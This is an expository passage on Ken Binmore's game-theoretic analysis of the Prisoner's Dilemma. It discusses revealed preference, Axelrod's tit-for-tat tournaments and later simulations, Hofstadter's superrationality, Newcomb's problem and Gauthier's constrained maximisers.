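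A player can care moderately about the other and still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that 3, 2, 1 and 0 now measure only the goods each trader ends up with, and that Adam's payoff is his own goods plus a fraction *w* of Eve's. If Eve's bag is full, he gets 2 + 2*w* by filling his own and 3 by leaving it empty. If hers is empty, he gets 3*w* by filling his own and 1 + *w* by leaving it empty. Leaving it empty is better in both cases if *w* is below 1/2. Binmore's biological rule of thumb gives a full cousin a weight of 1/8. With that weight, Adam gets 2.25 by cooperating and 3 by defecting if Eve's bag is full, and 0.375 and 1.125 if it is empty, so he still defects. If he cares about her more than half as much as about himself, cooperating becomes his dominant strategy, and he is no longer in the dilemma.

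Binmore does not think that cooperation in ordinary life is irrational. He explains it by reciprocity in repeated games, the same mechanism his critics cite against him. He also writes that almost everyone counts their change, and that game theorists call it irrational to trust people only when there is no good reason to.

Binmore rejects the idea that the single-play game shows why human cooperation is hard. He complains that a generation of scholars accepted this idea and then tried to prove that rational players would cooperate after all. He regards the game as the situation least favourable to cooperation, and compares the search for a solution with trying to explain why strong swimmers drown when someone throws them into a lake with their feet in concrete. Rational players don't cooperate in it, because the game lacks the conditions that make cooperation rational. In *Why all the fuss?*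 (2015), Binmore calls the analysis trivial and unworthy of the enormous literature about it.

Binmore argues that people would not have evolved as social animals if the single-play game were an adequate model of their lives. That is a good reason to doubt that most human dealings have this form, but it doesn't show that none do. The five-step argument would hold even if single plays were common, though more people would then find its conclusion unwelcome.

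### The charge of tautology

Some critics accept the reasoning but complain that it is empty. If the payoffs already record that Adam would defect, the conclusion that he defects seems only to repeat the premise. Sugden (1991) makes a similar point about economics generally. He argues that if rationality means only consistency, the phrase "rational-choice theory" is a tautology, because any theory of choice has to assume some consistent pattern.

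Binmore replies by asking who would dismiss 2 + 2 = 4 for the same reason. The comparison is fair for his main purpose, which is to refute attempted proofs that rational players cooperate. We can know that a sum contains an error because it contradicts arithmetic, even before we find the error. Similarly, anyone who starts with payoffs that record a preference for defecting whatever the other player does, and concludes that a consistent player would cooperate, must have changed something along the way.

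The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know what two actual traders will do. They can't learn from the argument about best replies whether the traders have the payoffs in the table, just as they can't learn from 2 + 2 = 4 how many bags are in the forest. Binmore makes the same complaint about other people's theories. He says that whether fitting payoffs to people's behaviour in experiments should be dismissed as tautological depends on whether the payoffs can predict what those people do in at least some new situations. By that standard, an economist who waits until both traders have defected and then says they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma hasn't explained why they defected.

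The argument has more content if the economist observes Adam's choices elsewhere, as step 1 requires. Suppose Adam leaves an empty bag both when he has seen that Eve's is full and when he has seen that hers is empty. The economist predicts that he will also leave an empty bag when he has not seen hers. This is probably right for most people, but it could be wrong. Adam might think only of his own gain when he has seen what Eve did, but think of the exchange as something they are doing together when he has not, and so fill his bag. Binmore would call him inconsistent. Step 2 therefore includes the assumption, which is not true by definition, that a person who would make the same choice whatever he learned will also make it without learning anything.

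### Choosing against one's own payoffs

A related objection is that revealed preference makes it impossible to play the Prisoner's Dilemma badly. If a player's move determines his payoffs, anyone who cooperates has shown that he was playing a different game, so there would be no point in advising anyone to defect.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, develops the objection most fully. He agrees that players should defect in a single play, but thinks that revealed preference is the wrong reason. He points out that if moves in the game defined the payoffs, a theorist would have to know how the players move before writing down the table, and would then have nothing left to analyse. One play also reveals too little to determine the payoffs, because Adam chooses once between two moves, while the table ranks four outcomes.

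Players can have preferences about things they cannot choose. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy would rather be accepted than refused, but he never chooses between the two, because Elizabeth decides. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, finds the same difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player prefers the other to cooperate. Adam would like Eve's bag to be full, but nothing he does with his own bag could reveal that preference.

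Binmore's one-person problems show that Adam prefers 3 to 2 and 1 to 0, but not that he prefers two full bags to two empty ones. Without that preference there would be no dilemma, since both traders could be content with empty bags. To find out whether he has it, someone would have to ask Adam what he would choose if he could decide what went into both bags. Binmore's definition allows for this, because it covers choices that people would make as well as those they do make. Lehtinen accepts payoffs based on such hypothetical choices, but agrees with Hausman that using them abandons the original aim of relying only on what an economist can observe. The argument for defecting still holds, because it uses only Adam's preferences for 3 over 2 and 1 over 0.

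Lehtinen's own argument for defecting is that Adam is really choosing between two gambles, and that leaving an empty bag has the higher expected payoff however likely Eve's bag is to be full. Under this argument, Adam could have exactly the payoffs in the table and still leave a full bag. He would be acting irrationally, but he would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

How much Binmore and Lehtinen disagree depends on which of Binmore's statements one considers. In *Game Theory*, Binmore says that a player who would not defect if she knew the other had cooperated is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This concerns a one-person problem, and Lehtinen could accept it. Elsewhere in Binmore's work, Lehtinen finds the stronger claim that cooperating by itself shows that a player was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

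The stronger claim is hard to defend, and Binmore himself has given a reason against it. Lehtinen quotes a 1996 remark of his about backward induction, the reasoning by which cooperation unravels from a known last round. Binmore wrote that any behaviour in certain finite games can be made to fit this reasoning if theorists may "fill in the payoffs after the event". The same is true of defecting in a single play, because an economist who infers the payoffs from the move itself can't be wrong and so can't learn anything from it.

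### If payoffs are motives or money

Hausman treats payoffs as a person's overall comparisons between outcomes, taking into account everything that matters to that person. These comparisons are states of mind that, together with beliefs, explain choices. On this view, Adam would leave an empty bag if he found Eve's full one because he prefers the result, the explanation Binmore rules out. The rest of the argument hardly changes, since Adam still prefers the result of leaving an empty bag whatever Eve does, and so defects if he acts on his preferences. Hausman's view also makes it easy to describe someone who cooperates against his preferences, perhaps because he is confused about the game.

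The comparisons must include everything Adam cares about. Suppose that 3, 2, 1 and 0 measure only how much he wants the goods, and that he also minds breaking his word to Eve, by 1.5 on the same scale. An empty bag is then worth 1.5 to him if hers is full and −0.5 if hers is empty, while a full bag is worth 2 or 0. It is therefore rational for him to fill his bag in both cases, even though defecting would get him more goods. According to Lehtinen, Binmore avoids this problem by separating the modelling of a game from its analysis. The modeller includes motives such as sympathy or commitment in the payoffs, and may not add them during the analysis to change the result.

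Money is the clearest example of an incomplete measure. In *Game Theory*, Binmore describes two players who each have access to a pot of money. Each can either give the other player $2 from the pot or take $1 for themselves. If both give, they get $2 each, and if both take, they get $1 each. If only one gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3. These amounts match the payoffs in the bag exchange, but Binmore points out that they can serve as payoffs only if the players care about nothing except money. Taking leaves a player $1 richer than giving, whatever the other player does, but a rational person could still give if she would gladly pay $1 for a stranger to receive $2.

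The conclusion that rational players defect in a single play therefore depends on the payoffs including everything that matters to them, but the conclusion that repeated-game solutions don't apply to a single play does not. Even if the payoffs are only dollars, the folk theorem can't make giving more profitable when nobody will ever respond to it. A person who gives needs some other reason, such as concern for the stranger. Past repetition may still explain her behaviour, and Binmore suspects that many people who cooperate in laboratories are following habits that benefit them in their continuing relationships. But those earlier benefits don't make the habit profitable in a single play.

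## Binmore's criticism of tit-for-tat

Binmore also rejects the idea that tit-for-tat explains how people who expect to meet again come to cooperate. Many science writers took that idea from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Binmore's argument about single plays does not depend on whether he is right about tit-for-tat.

### The tournament and the simulation

Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The first tournament had 14 entries. Axelrod circulated the results and then held a second tournament with 63. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both times. It can never finish ahead of its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the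 opponent has defected. It won on average score because it and many of its opponents did well together.

Axelrod then simulated evolution among the 63 programs. Each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score relative to the average. A program with 10 percent of the population that scored 2 when the average was 1.6 would have 12.5 percent in the next generation. After a thousand generations, tit-for-tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

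Axelrod gave four reasons for tit-for-tat's success. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, so it avoids unnecessary conflict. It is retaliatory, which discourages opponents from continuing to defect. It is forgiving, because it goes back to cooperating as soon as the opponent does. And it is clear, so opponents can see that they do better by cooperating with it.

Binmore answered these claims in a 1998 review of Axelrod's sequel, *The Complexity of Cooperation*. The folk theorem shows that a repeated game can have a huge number of equilibria, and Binmore considers it important that Axelrod drew attention to evolution as a way of selecting among them. But of the four virtues, Binmore accepts only retaliation, and only for two-player games.

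### Fixed match lengths and other starting points

The economist John Nachbar objected that Axelrod had simulated the wrong game. Axelrod had told the entrants that each match would have a small chance of ending after every move, but he drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, infer that the lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. The game therefore had a last possible round, and cooperation should unravel backwards from round 308.

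Cooperation survived because the 63 entries were a small selection of the possible strategies. Nachbar (1989) showed in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* that the game restricted to those entries had many equilibria with full cooperation and none with full defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the unrestricted finite game, cooperation eventually died out, although partial cooperation could last a long time.

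Binmore agrees that Axelrod simulated a finite game by mistake, but thinks the results may still be valid because none of the 63 programs tried to exploit the end of a match. Bruce Linster reran the simulation with the infinitely repeated game and got results close to Axelrod's. These results were more modest than their reputation, since a mixture of programs survived and tit-for-tat, though the most common, made up only a little more than 1/6 of the population.

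That figure comes from a population in which all 63 programs start with equal shares. Axelrod tried six starting populations, and tit-for-tat was the most common survivor in five. When Linster explored the possible starting points systematically, tit-for-tat came first from only about a quarter of them, though this is still a good result for one program among 63.

Linster also replaced the 63 entries with the 26 different strategies that finite automata with at most two states can play. A finite automaton is a machine whose current state determines its move and whose next state depends on the opponent's move. Tit-for-tat has one state for cooperating and one for defecting, and always goes to the state that matches the opponent's last move. The grim strategy has the same two states but never leaves the defecting one. From a wide range of starting points, the population settled on a mixture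 in which more than half played grim.

This is good evidence against the claim that a successful strategy must be forgiving, but only where players make no mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one accidental defection between two grim players starts a long run of mutual defection. Mistakes hurt tit-for-tat too, by setting off rounds of alternating defections. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes average 1.5 a round in a long match with the bag payoffs, no better than if they had moved at random. Players who make mistakes therefore need a more forgiving strategy than tit-for-tat.

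### Strategies that open by defecting

Axelrod himself found evidence against niceness. In 1987 he ran 40 simulations of 50 generations each, using a genetic algorithm, a program that creates new strategies by mutating and recombining old ones. Eleven of the simulations ended with strategies that Binmore calls "mean machines", which open by defecting, thriving. Axelrod thought their success was temporary. Probst later ran far more simulations for much longer, and found that tit-for-tat and similar strategies succeeded only early on and that the mean machines won in the long run.

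The simplest mean machine is tat-for-tit. It starts by defecting, then switches between defecting and cooperating each time the opponent defects. Two tat-for-tit players therefore defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one. Against someone who always cooperates, tat-for-tit always defects. The table shows what the player on the left averages per round in a long match, using the bag payoffs.

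| | Against tit-for-tat | Against tat-for-tit | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Tat-for-tit** | 4/3 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Axelrod replied that mean machines do well only while there are suckers to exploit, and that in longer simulations they would have eliminated their victims and then declined. Binmore accepts this reasoning for players who always defect. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, constant defectors get only 1 from each other and from tit-for-tat players, while tit-for-tat players get 2 from each other.

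Tat-for-tit players don't depend on victims in this way, because they also get 2 from each other. In a population that contains only tit-for-tat and tat-for-tit, whichever starts with more than half takes over. Axelrod and a colleague, Jianzhong Wu, later added tat-for-tit and three other strategies to the original 63, and tat-for-tit did not establish itself. Binmore answers that it failed because of the mix of strategies they started with.

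This answer shows that evolution can favour strategies that open by defecting, but not that it usually will. For the stronger claim, Binmore relies mainly on Probst. He also cites the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, whose 1993 simulations reached steady cooperation in 90 percent of runs. In about 92 percent of those runs, the dominant strategies were close to one called Pavlov, which switches between cooperating and defecting by the same rule as tat-for-tit. But the simulated players made occasional mistakes, so the opening move had almost no effect on the result of a long match. The simulations therefore support the switching rule but provide little evidence about whether it is better to open by defecting.

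### When complexity is costly

Tit-for-tat has a further weakness if added complexity reduces a player's payoff, as Andreozzi (2022) explains in *Ken Binmore*, a study of Binmore's work on behaviour and cooperation. In a population of tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so nobody uses the ability to retaliate. A player who always cooperates does just as well and needs only one state instead of two. If the second state reduces the payoff by 0.01 a round, unconditional cooperators get 2 and tit-for-tat players get 1.99, so unconditional cooperators spread.

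Once unconditional cooperators spread, they make the population vulnerable to defectors. A player who always defects gets 3 a round from unconditional cooperators and 1 from tit-for-tat players. When unconditional cooperators are more than half the population, this averages more than 2, and defectors can invade. The penalty for complexity only speeds up the spread of unconditional cooperators. Even without it, nothing in a population of tit-for-tat players stops them from becoming more common by chance.

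Tat-for-tit is protected against unconditional cooperators because its players use both states when they meet each other. A player who tried to save a state by always cooperating would get 0. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) uses a modified definition of evolutionary stability to show that a population of tat-for-tit players can survive. It also shows that only outcomes with the highest total payoff can last. In their model, evolution leads to cooperation, but through strategies that first test whether the opponent can be exploited.

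The bag payoffs are a borderline case for tat-for-tit. A player who always defects against it gets 1 and 3 in alternate rounds. This averages 2, the same as tat-for-tit players get from each other, and always defecting needs only one state. Tat-for-tit is safe from such players only if T + P is less than 2R, so the temptation payoff T would have to be less than 3.

Other theorists dispute Binmore and Samuelson's more optimistic prediction, that evolution will produce full cooperation. Volij (*In defense of DEFECT*, 2001) used the standard definition of evolutionary stability, with complexity as a tie-breaker, and found that only permanent defection is stable. For any strategy with more than one state, there is another that makes the same moves within the population but ignores what the opponent does. This second strategy does equally well and can spread, after which a defector can exploit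 it. Cooper (*Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, 1996) gave complexity a small but definite cost and got a folk theorem instead of Binmore and Samuelson's single level of payoff. The prediction of full cooperation therefore depends heavily on how the model treats complexity. The objection to tit-for-tat holds in all three models, because a player facing tit-for-tat does better with the simpler strategy of always cooperating.

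### An onlooker who punishes

If strategies that test their opponents do so well, it is unclear why people are often nice to strangers from the start. Binmore explains this by adding a third person who observes the game. In his example, three people are alive at any time. In each period, two chosen at random play the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watches. Occasionally one dies and a newcomer takes their place. Everyone normally cooperates, and anyone who cheats can expect their next opponent to defect, whoever that is.

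Yesterday the three were Adam, Eve and Ichabod. Ichabod died overnight, Olive replaced him, and she is now matched with Adam. If Adam and Olive were alone, they might reach an equilibrium in which each first tries to exploit the other. But Eve is watching, and if Adam cheats Olive, Eve will punish him when she next plays him. He therefore cooperates with Olive from the first move, even though he has never met her.

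With the bag payoffs, Adam is easier to deter from cheating Olive if Eve punishes him too. Suppose that a cheat can make amends by leaving a full bag in his next exchange while the other player leaves an empty one. If Adam cheats Olive, he gains 1 now but gets 0 instead of 2 in his next exchange. He has a two-in-three chance of playing in any period, so with a discount factor of *d* this loss is worth 4*d*/(3 − *d*) to him now. Cheating doesn't pay if *d* is at least 0.6. If only Olive punished him, the punishment would have to wait until he met her again, which has a one-in-three chance of happening in each period, and *d* would have to be at least 0.75.

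The victim therefore doesn't need to retaliate, so Binmore limits that lesson to pairs. He thinks that people who praise tit-for-tat are often remembering life inside a group like this one, where children learn to treat other insiders well, but not necessarily outsiders. Axelrod used tit-for-tat to explain the informal truces of the First World War, when some British and German units stopped shelling each other. Binmore objects that these soldiers had not begun by being nice, and a model in which everyone cooperates at the outset can't explain how enemies start to cooperate.

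### Which traits win in larger tournaments

Knight and colleagues later got the surviving code for Axelrod's 63 programs working again and ran his second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs. Another 31 percent went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a cycle of alternating defections. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner, but it faced a favorable set of programs. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, most of the top places went to those that computers had trained through repeated play. Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place.

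*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the results of about 45,600 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. Match lengths varied, and some tournaments included mistakes. No strategy did well in all the tournaments. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), found that tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking in tournaments without mistakes or random endings.

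The 2024 results support Axelrod on niceness, at least when matches are long or players make no mistakes. They also support retaliation, especially in short matches, and more generosity when mistakes occur. Axelrod had advised against complexity and envy, but the winners were often complicated and somewhat envious, meaning that they tried to outscore their opponents. They also tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament.

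The finding on niceness is some evidence against Binmore, but these tournaments don't test the same thing as Probst's simulations. A tournament measures scores against a fixed set of opponents, whereas in an evolving population the unsuccessful opponents disappear. The trained strategies also had an advantage because they had practised against many of the same opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues note that earlier research had found such strategies cooperating with strong opponents and exploiting weak ones. Tat-for-tit similarly cooperates with copies of itself and exploits unconditional cooperators, but it has to defect first to find out which it is facing.

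## Arguments that rational players can cooperate in a single play

Binmore argues that results about repeated games give nobody a reason to cooperate in a single play. Philosophers have proposed several other reasons that don't depend on later rounds. Each proposal has to overcome the first two steps of his argument, from which he concludes that a consistent player with the payoffs in the table defects.

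One way to argue that rational players can cooperate is to add something to the situation, such as a link between the two players' choices, so that the payoff table no longer describes it properly. Rational players may then cooperate, but they are not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their cooperation is consistent with Binmore's argument. The other way is to keep the table and deny that rational players must make best replies. This contradicts Binmore and requires a different standard of rational choice.

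### If everybody did the same

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. If everyone left empty bags, Adam would get 1 instead of 2, so he cannot want that as a general law. Benedict de Spinoza similarly wrote that if reason advised one man to save his life by treachery, it would advise all men to do so.

Binmore compares both philosophers to his mother, who used to ask him to suppose that everybody behaved as badly as he did. He would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me." Adam decides only what goes into his own bag. Eve packs hers without seeing it, so leaving his empty does not make everyone else do the same.

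This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Adam will end up with more by following Kant. But Kant's test concerns which principles are acceptable, and Adam can apply it without expecting anyone else to do so. If Adam follows the test because he cares about acting on principle, his payoffs should include that concern, and he may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If he treats the test as a limit on how he may pursue his payoffs, he has a different standard of rationality from Binmore's. He then has to defend that limit as a moral principle, since obeying it lowers his payoff by 1 whatever Eve does.

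Binmore accepts that what everybody does is sometimes an excellent reason for doing the same. In the Driving Game in *Game Theory*, for example, two drivers each choose a side of the road. If everyone else keeps left, Adam should too, because that is his best reply. But in the bag exchange, copying someone who cooperates is never a best reply.

### Superrational players

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, tried to show that cooperation follows from reason, without any appeal to morality. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 if they calculate correctly. Likewise, if reason determines what to do in the bag exchange, two perfectly rational traders will reach the same answer. Either both leave full bags and get 2 each, or both leave empty bags and get 1 each. Both prefer 2, so Hofstadter concludes that reason recommends a full bag. He calls players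 superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so.

Choosing at random does not improve on this. If both traders fill their bags with probability *x*, each gets on average

2*x*² + 3*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² = 1 + *x*,

which is highest when *x* is 1.

Hofstadter knew that this would sound to many people like a belief in voodoo, as if Adam's decision could fill Eve's bag. He answered with another example from arithmetic. Suppose a child is about to write 49, checks the sum and changes it to 39. The child should now expect the other children to have written 39 too, although their answers were already sealed in envelopes. In the same way, if Adam changes his mind about what reason requires, he should also change his mind about what an equally rational Eve has packed. Hofstadter thought Adam should therefore cooperate even if her sealed bag is already on the table. If he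 is tempted to exploit her, he should realise that she has had the same idea and that her bag is empty.

Binmore calls this kind of reasoning the Symmetry Fallacy and attributes it to Anatol Rapoport, the psychologist who submitted tit-for-tat to Axelrod's tournament. We can know that two rational players will agree without knowing what they will agree on. The schoolchildren both write 39 because it is correct, and they work it out without considering what would follow if everyone wrote something else. If a rational choice is a best reply, the correct answer in the bag exchange is an empty bag, so both traders choose it and get 1 each. Hofstadter gets a different result by letting each trader choose between two full bags and two empty ones, but neither trader has that choice.

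He could reply that this assumes the standard he rejects. For him, the rational choice is the one that would be best for a player if all rational players made it. The payoff table doesn't rule that standard out. But it gives Adam a reason to fill his bag only if he can rely on Eve to be superrational too, and to rely on him in turn. If he fills his bag and she is rational in Binmore's sense, he gets 0.

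Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends chosen for their intelligence. Each made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. For each pairing, *Scientific American* paid both players $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player received $5 and the other received nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Hofstadter hoped that all of them would cooperate and expected that most would. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Any one of the six would have received $39 by defecting instead.

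Even some of those who cooperated did so for other reasons. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Axelrod, whose tournaments had done much to publicise cooperation in the repeated game, defected without any qualms. The result suggests that a superrational player would be unwise to assume that intelligent strangers are superrational too, though it does not refute a claim about ideal reasoners.

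### When the other player is likely to match

A more modest argument assumes only that the two players tend to act alike, whether or not they are perfectly rational. In the extreme case, Eve is a replica of Adam and must do whatever he does. Usually the resemblance is imperfect, so let *p* be the probability that Eve's move matches Adam's, whichever move he makes.

If Adam fills his bag, he gets 2 when she matches him and 0 when she does not, which is 2*p* on average. If he leaves it empty, he gets 1 when she matches him and 3 when she does not, which is *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*. Filling it gives the higher average when

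2*p* > 3 − 2*p*,

so *p* must be more than 3/4. If *p* is 0.9, for instance, he can expect 1.8 from a full bag and 1.2 from an empty one.

This calculation uses evidential decision theory, in which Adam judges each move by what he would expect to happen if he learned that he had made it. Under causal decision theory, he considers only what his move would cause. He cannot affect what is in Eve's bag, so he uses the same probability that it is full for both moves. Choosing an empty bag is then better by 1, as it was for two unrelated strangers.

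Philosophers have argued about the same conflict in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to them in 1969. A person sees $1,000 in a transparent box, next to an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box, or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. People who take only the opaque box usually find $1 million in it. But whatever it contains, a person who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have by taking the opaque box alone.

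Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. In the bag example, Adam's own goods are worth 1 to him and correspond to the visible thousand dollars, which he can keep or give up. Eve's goods are worth 2 to him and correspond to the million. He gets them only if she fills her bag, which he cannot influence. Her choice also serves as the prediction, because the choice of someone who thinks like Adam and faces the same decision is evidence of what he will do. Lewis notes that the prediction need not come before Adam's choice or be very reliable.

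The reliability required depends on the payoffs. Lewis shows that evidential reasoning favours giving up the smaller prize when the average reliability is above (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. With a thousand and a million dollars, this is 0.5005, barely better than chance. With the bags, *k* is 1/2, so the threshold is again 3/4. Lewis uses his low figure to argue that real Prisoner's Dilemmas often raise Newcomb's problem. The argument is weaker for ordinary exchanges, in which each side values the other's goods only somewhat more than its own. Adam may well think that a stranger is slightly more likely to fill her bag if he fills his, but a slight difference doesn't reach the 3/4 threshold.

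Lewis himself thinks that both players should defect, however alike they are. He accepts that people who cooperate with someone likely to make the same choice can expect to do better than people who defect against such a player. But each cooperator could have had 1 more by defecting, because the other player's choice would have been the same.

Leslie (1991) thinks that Lewis failed to see the force of his own points. He imagines a universe in two matching halves, where a person who throws a stone can be sure that his double throws one too. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone at one in his own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that, although it is not real causation, it guarantees results just as well. The example is persuasive because the double cannot fail to match him. Two strangers in a forest have no such guarantee, and Adam does not gain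 any control over Eve just because people of a certain kind tend to act alike.

*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses the distinction between single and repeated games to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. On this account, someone who faces the problem an indefinite number of times should take one box, just as cooperation can be rational in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but someone who faces it only once should take both. People who take one box therefore have the right answer to the repeated problem. This explanation fits Binmore's view and may account for the intuition, but it will not satisfy someone who has a theoretical reason for taking one box and knows the choice will never recur.

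### Whether similar players still face a dilemma

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that Lewis's comparison removes what makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a dilemma. He argues that the game matches Newcomb's problem only if the players are highly confident that they will act alike. But then they cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which only one of them cooperates. Adam no longer hopes to get 3 or fears getting 0, so he is left choosing between 2 and 1.

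If Eve is certain to match Adam, they are choosing between only two outcomes, and a payoff of 2 is better than a payoff of 1. In Binmore's terms, this reasoning is correct but analyzes the wrong game, which is a strong objection to using perfect replicas as an argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The objection is weaker when the match is imperfect. Suppose *p* is 0.8. Adam can expect 1.6 from a full bag and 1.4 from an empty one, so evidential reasoning favors cooperation. But there is still a one-in-five chance that Eve does the opposite, so all four outcomes remain possible. Lewis did not require near-certainty, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also concludes that Bermúdez's objection fails.

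Bermúdez's second argument is that Eve is a player with her own aims, whereas Newcomb's predictor is not. This difference matters to a theorist analysing both sides of the game, but less to Adam, who in both cases has to decide whether to treat his own choice as evidence about something he cannot affect.

The philosopher Howard Sobel pointed out that players can expect to act alike for reasons that don't support cooperation. Suppose Adam is 95 percent sure that he will leave an empty bag and, on separate grounds, 95 percent sure that Eve will too. The chance that they match is then about 90 percent. But if he surprised himself by filling his bag, he would still expect hers to be empty. His expectation that they will match supports cooperation only if his own move changes what he believes about hers.

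The economist Giacomo Bonanno makes this condition explicit by giving each player a separate belief about the other for each move he could make himself. Let *a* be the probability that Adam assigns to Eve's bag being full if he fills his own, and *b* the probability he assigns if he does not. A full bag gives him 2*a* on average, and an empty one gives him 3*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 2*b*. Cooperating is therefore better if

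*a* − *b* > 1/2.

In Sobel's example, *a* and *b* are both 0.05, so the difference between them is zero. If Eve matches Adam with probability *p* whatever he does, the difference is 2*p* − 1, and the condition again becomes *p* > 3/4.

The usual argument for defecting assumes that *a* equals *b*. Without that assumption, both players can cooperate while each chooses what is best given their beliefs and is sure that the other is doing the same. Believing that the other player is rational therefore does not by itself rule out cooperation. But a causal decision theorist would say that Adam must not change his estimate of Eve's choice when he considers changing his own, since they pack separately. Models like Bonanno's make the disputed assumption clear, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each side still has committed supporters.

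Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a concept designed to make cooperation rational in a single play. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's move is the best one given what it indicates about the other player's move. Both traders filling their bags can be an equilibrium if each expects that leaving their own bag empty would go with finding the other's empty. Both leaving their bags empty can also be an equilibrium if neither thinks that filling their own would be a sign that the other's is full. The concept therefore permits cooperation but doesn't require it, and the players still need evidence that they are alike in a way that links their moves.

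### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interest gives people a reason to be moral. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, illustrates the problem with Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, treated as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, each person does better by keeping the right to use force, but both would prefer the peace they could have if both gave it up. Gauthier's solution is to consider what kind of person it is in one's interest to be before considering which move to make.

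Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always makes the best reply. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that the argument has two stages. The first is that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because this disposition brings the highest payoff a person can realistically get. The second is that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

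The first stage depends on how well people can recognise each other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser with probability *q*, and cooperates while he defects. Otherwise both defect. With the bag payoffs, the possibilities are as follows.

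| | Meets a constrained maximiser | Meets a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximiser** | 2 with probability *p*, otherwise 1 | 0 with probability *q*, otherwise 1 |
| **Straightforward maximiser** | 3 with probability *q*, otherwise 1 | 1 |

Everyone starts from the 1 that joint defection brings. A constrained maximiser gains 1 whenever she and another recognise each other and loses 1 whenever someone exploits her, so her average payoff is

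1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever he exploits someone, so his average payoff is

1 + 2*rq*.

Hers is higher if *rp* is greater than (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*, which simplifies to (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better on average than straightforward maximisers only when mutual recognition (probability *p*) is more than three times as likely as exploitation (probability *q*). When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages 1.3 and a straightforward maximiser 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser averages 1.25 and the straightforward maximiser 1.3.

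The condition is harder to meet when constrained maximisers are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, *p*/*q* must be more than 11. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, it must be more than 2. Gauthier's theory may therefore explain why people in an already cooperative society should stay cooperative, but it is less able to explain how the first few constrained maximisers could have benefited.

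### Whether people can see each other's dispositions

Binmore calls the belief that people can reliably read each other's dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. Besides Gauthier, he criticises the economist Robert Frank, who argued that involuntary facial expressions and other signs reveal whether a person can be trusted. According to Binmore, Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists. Binmore adds that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit.

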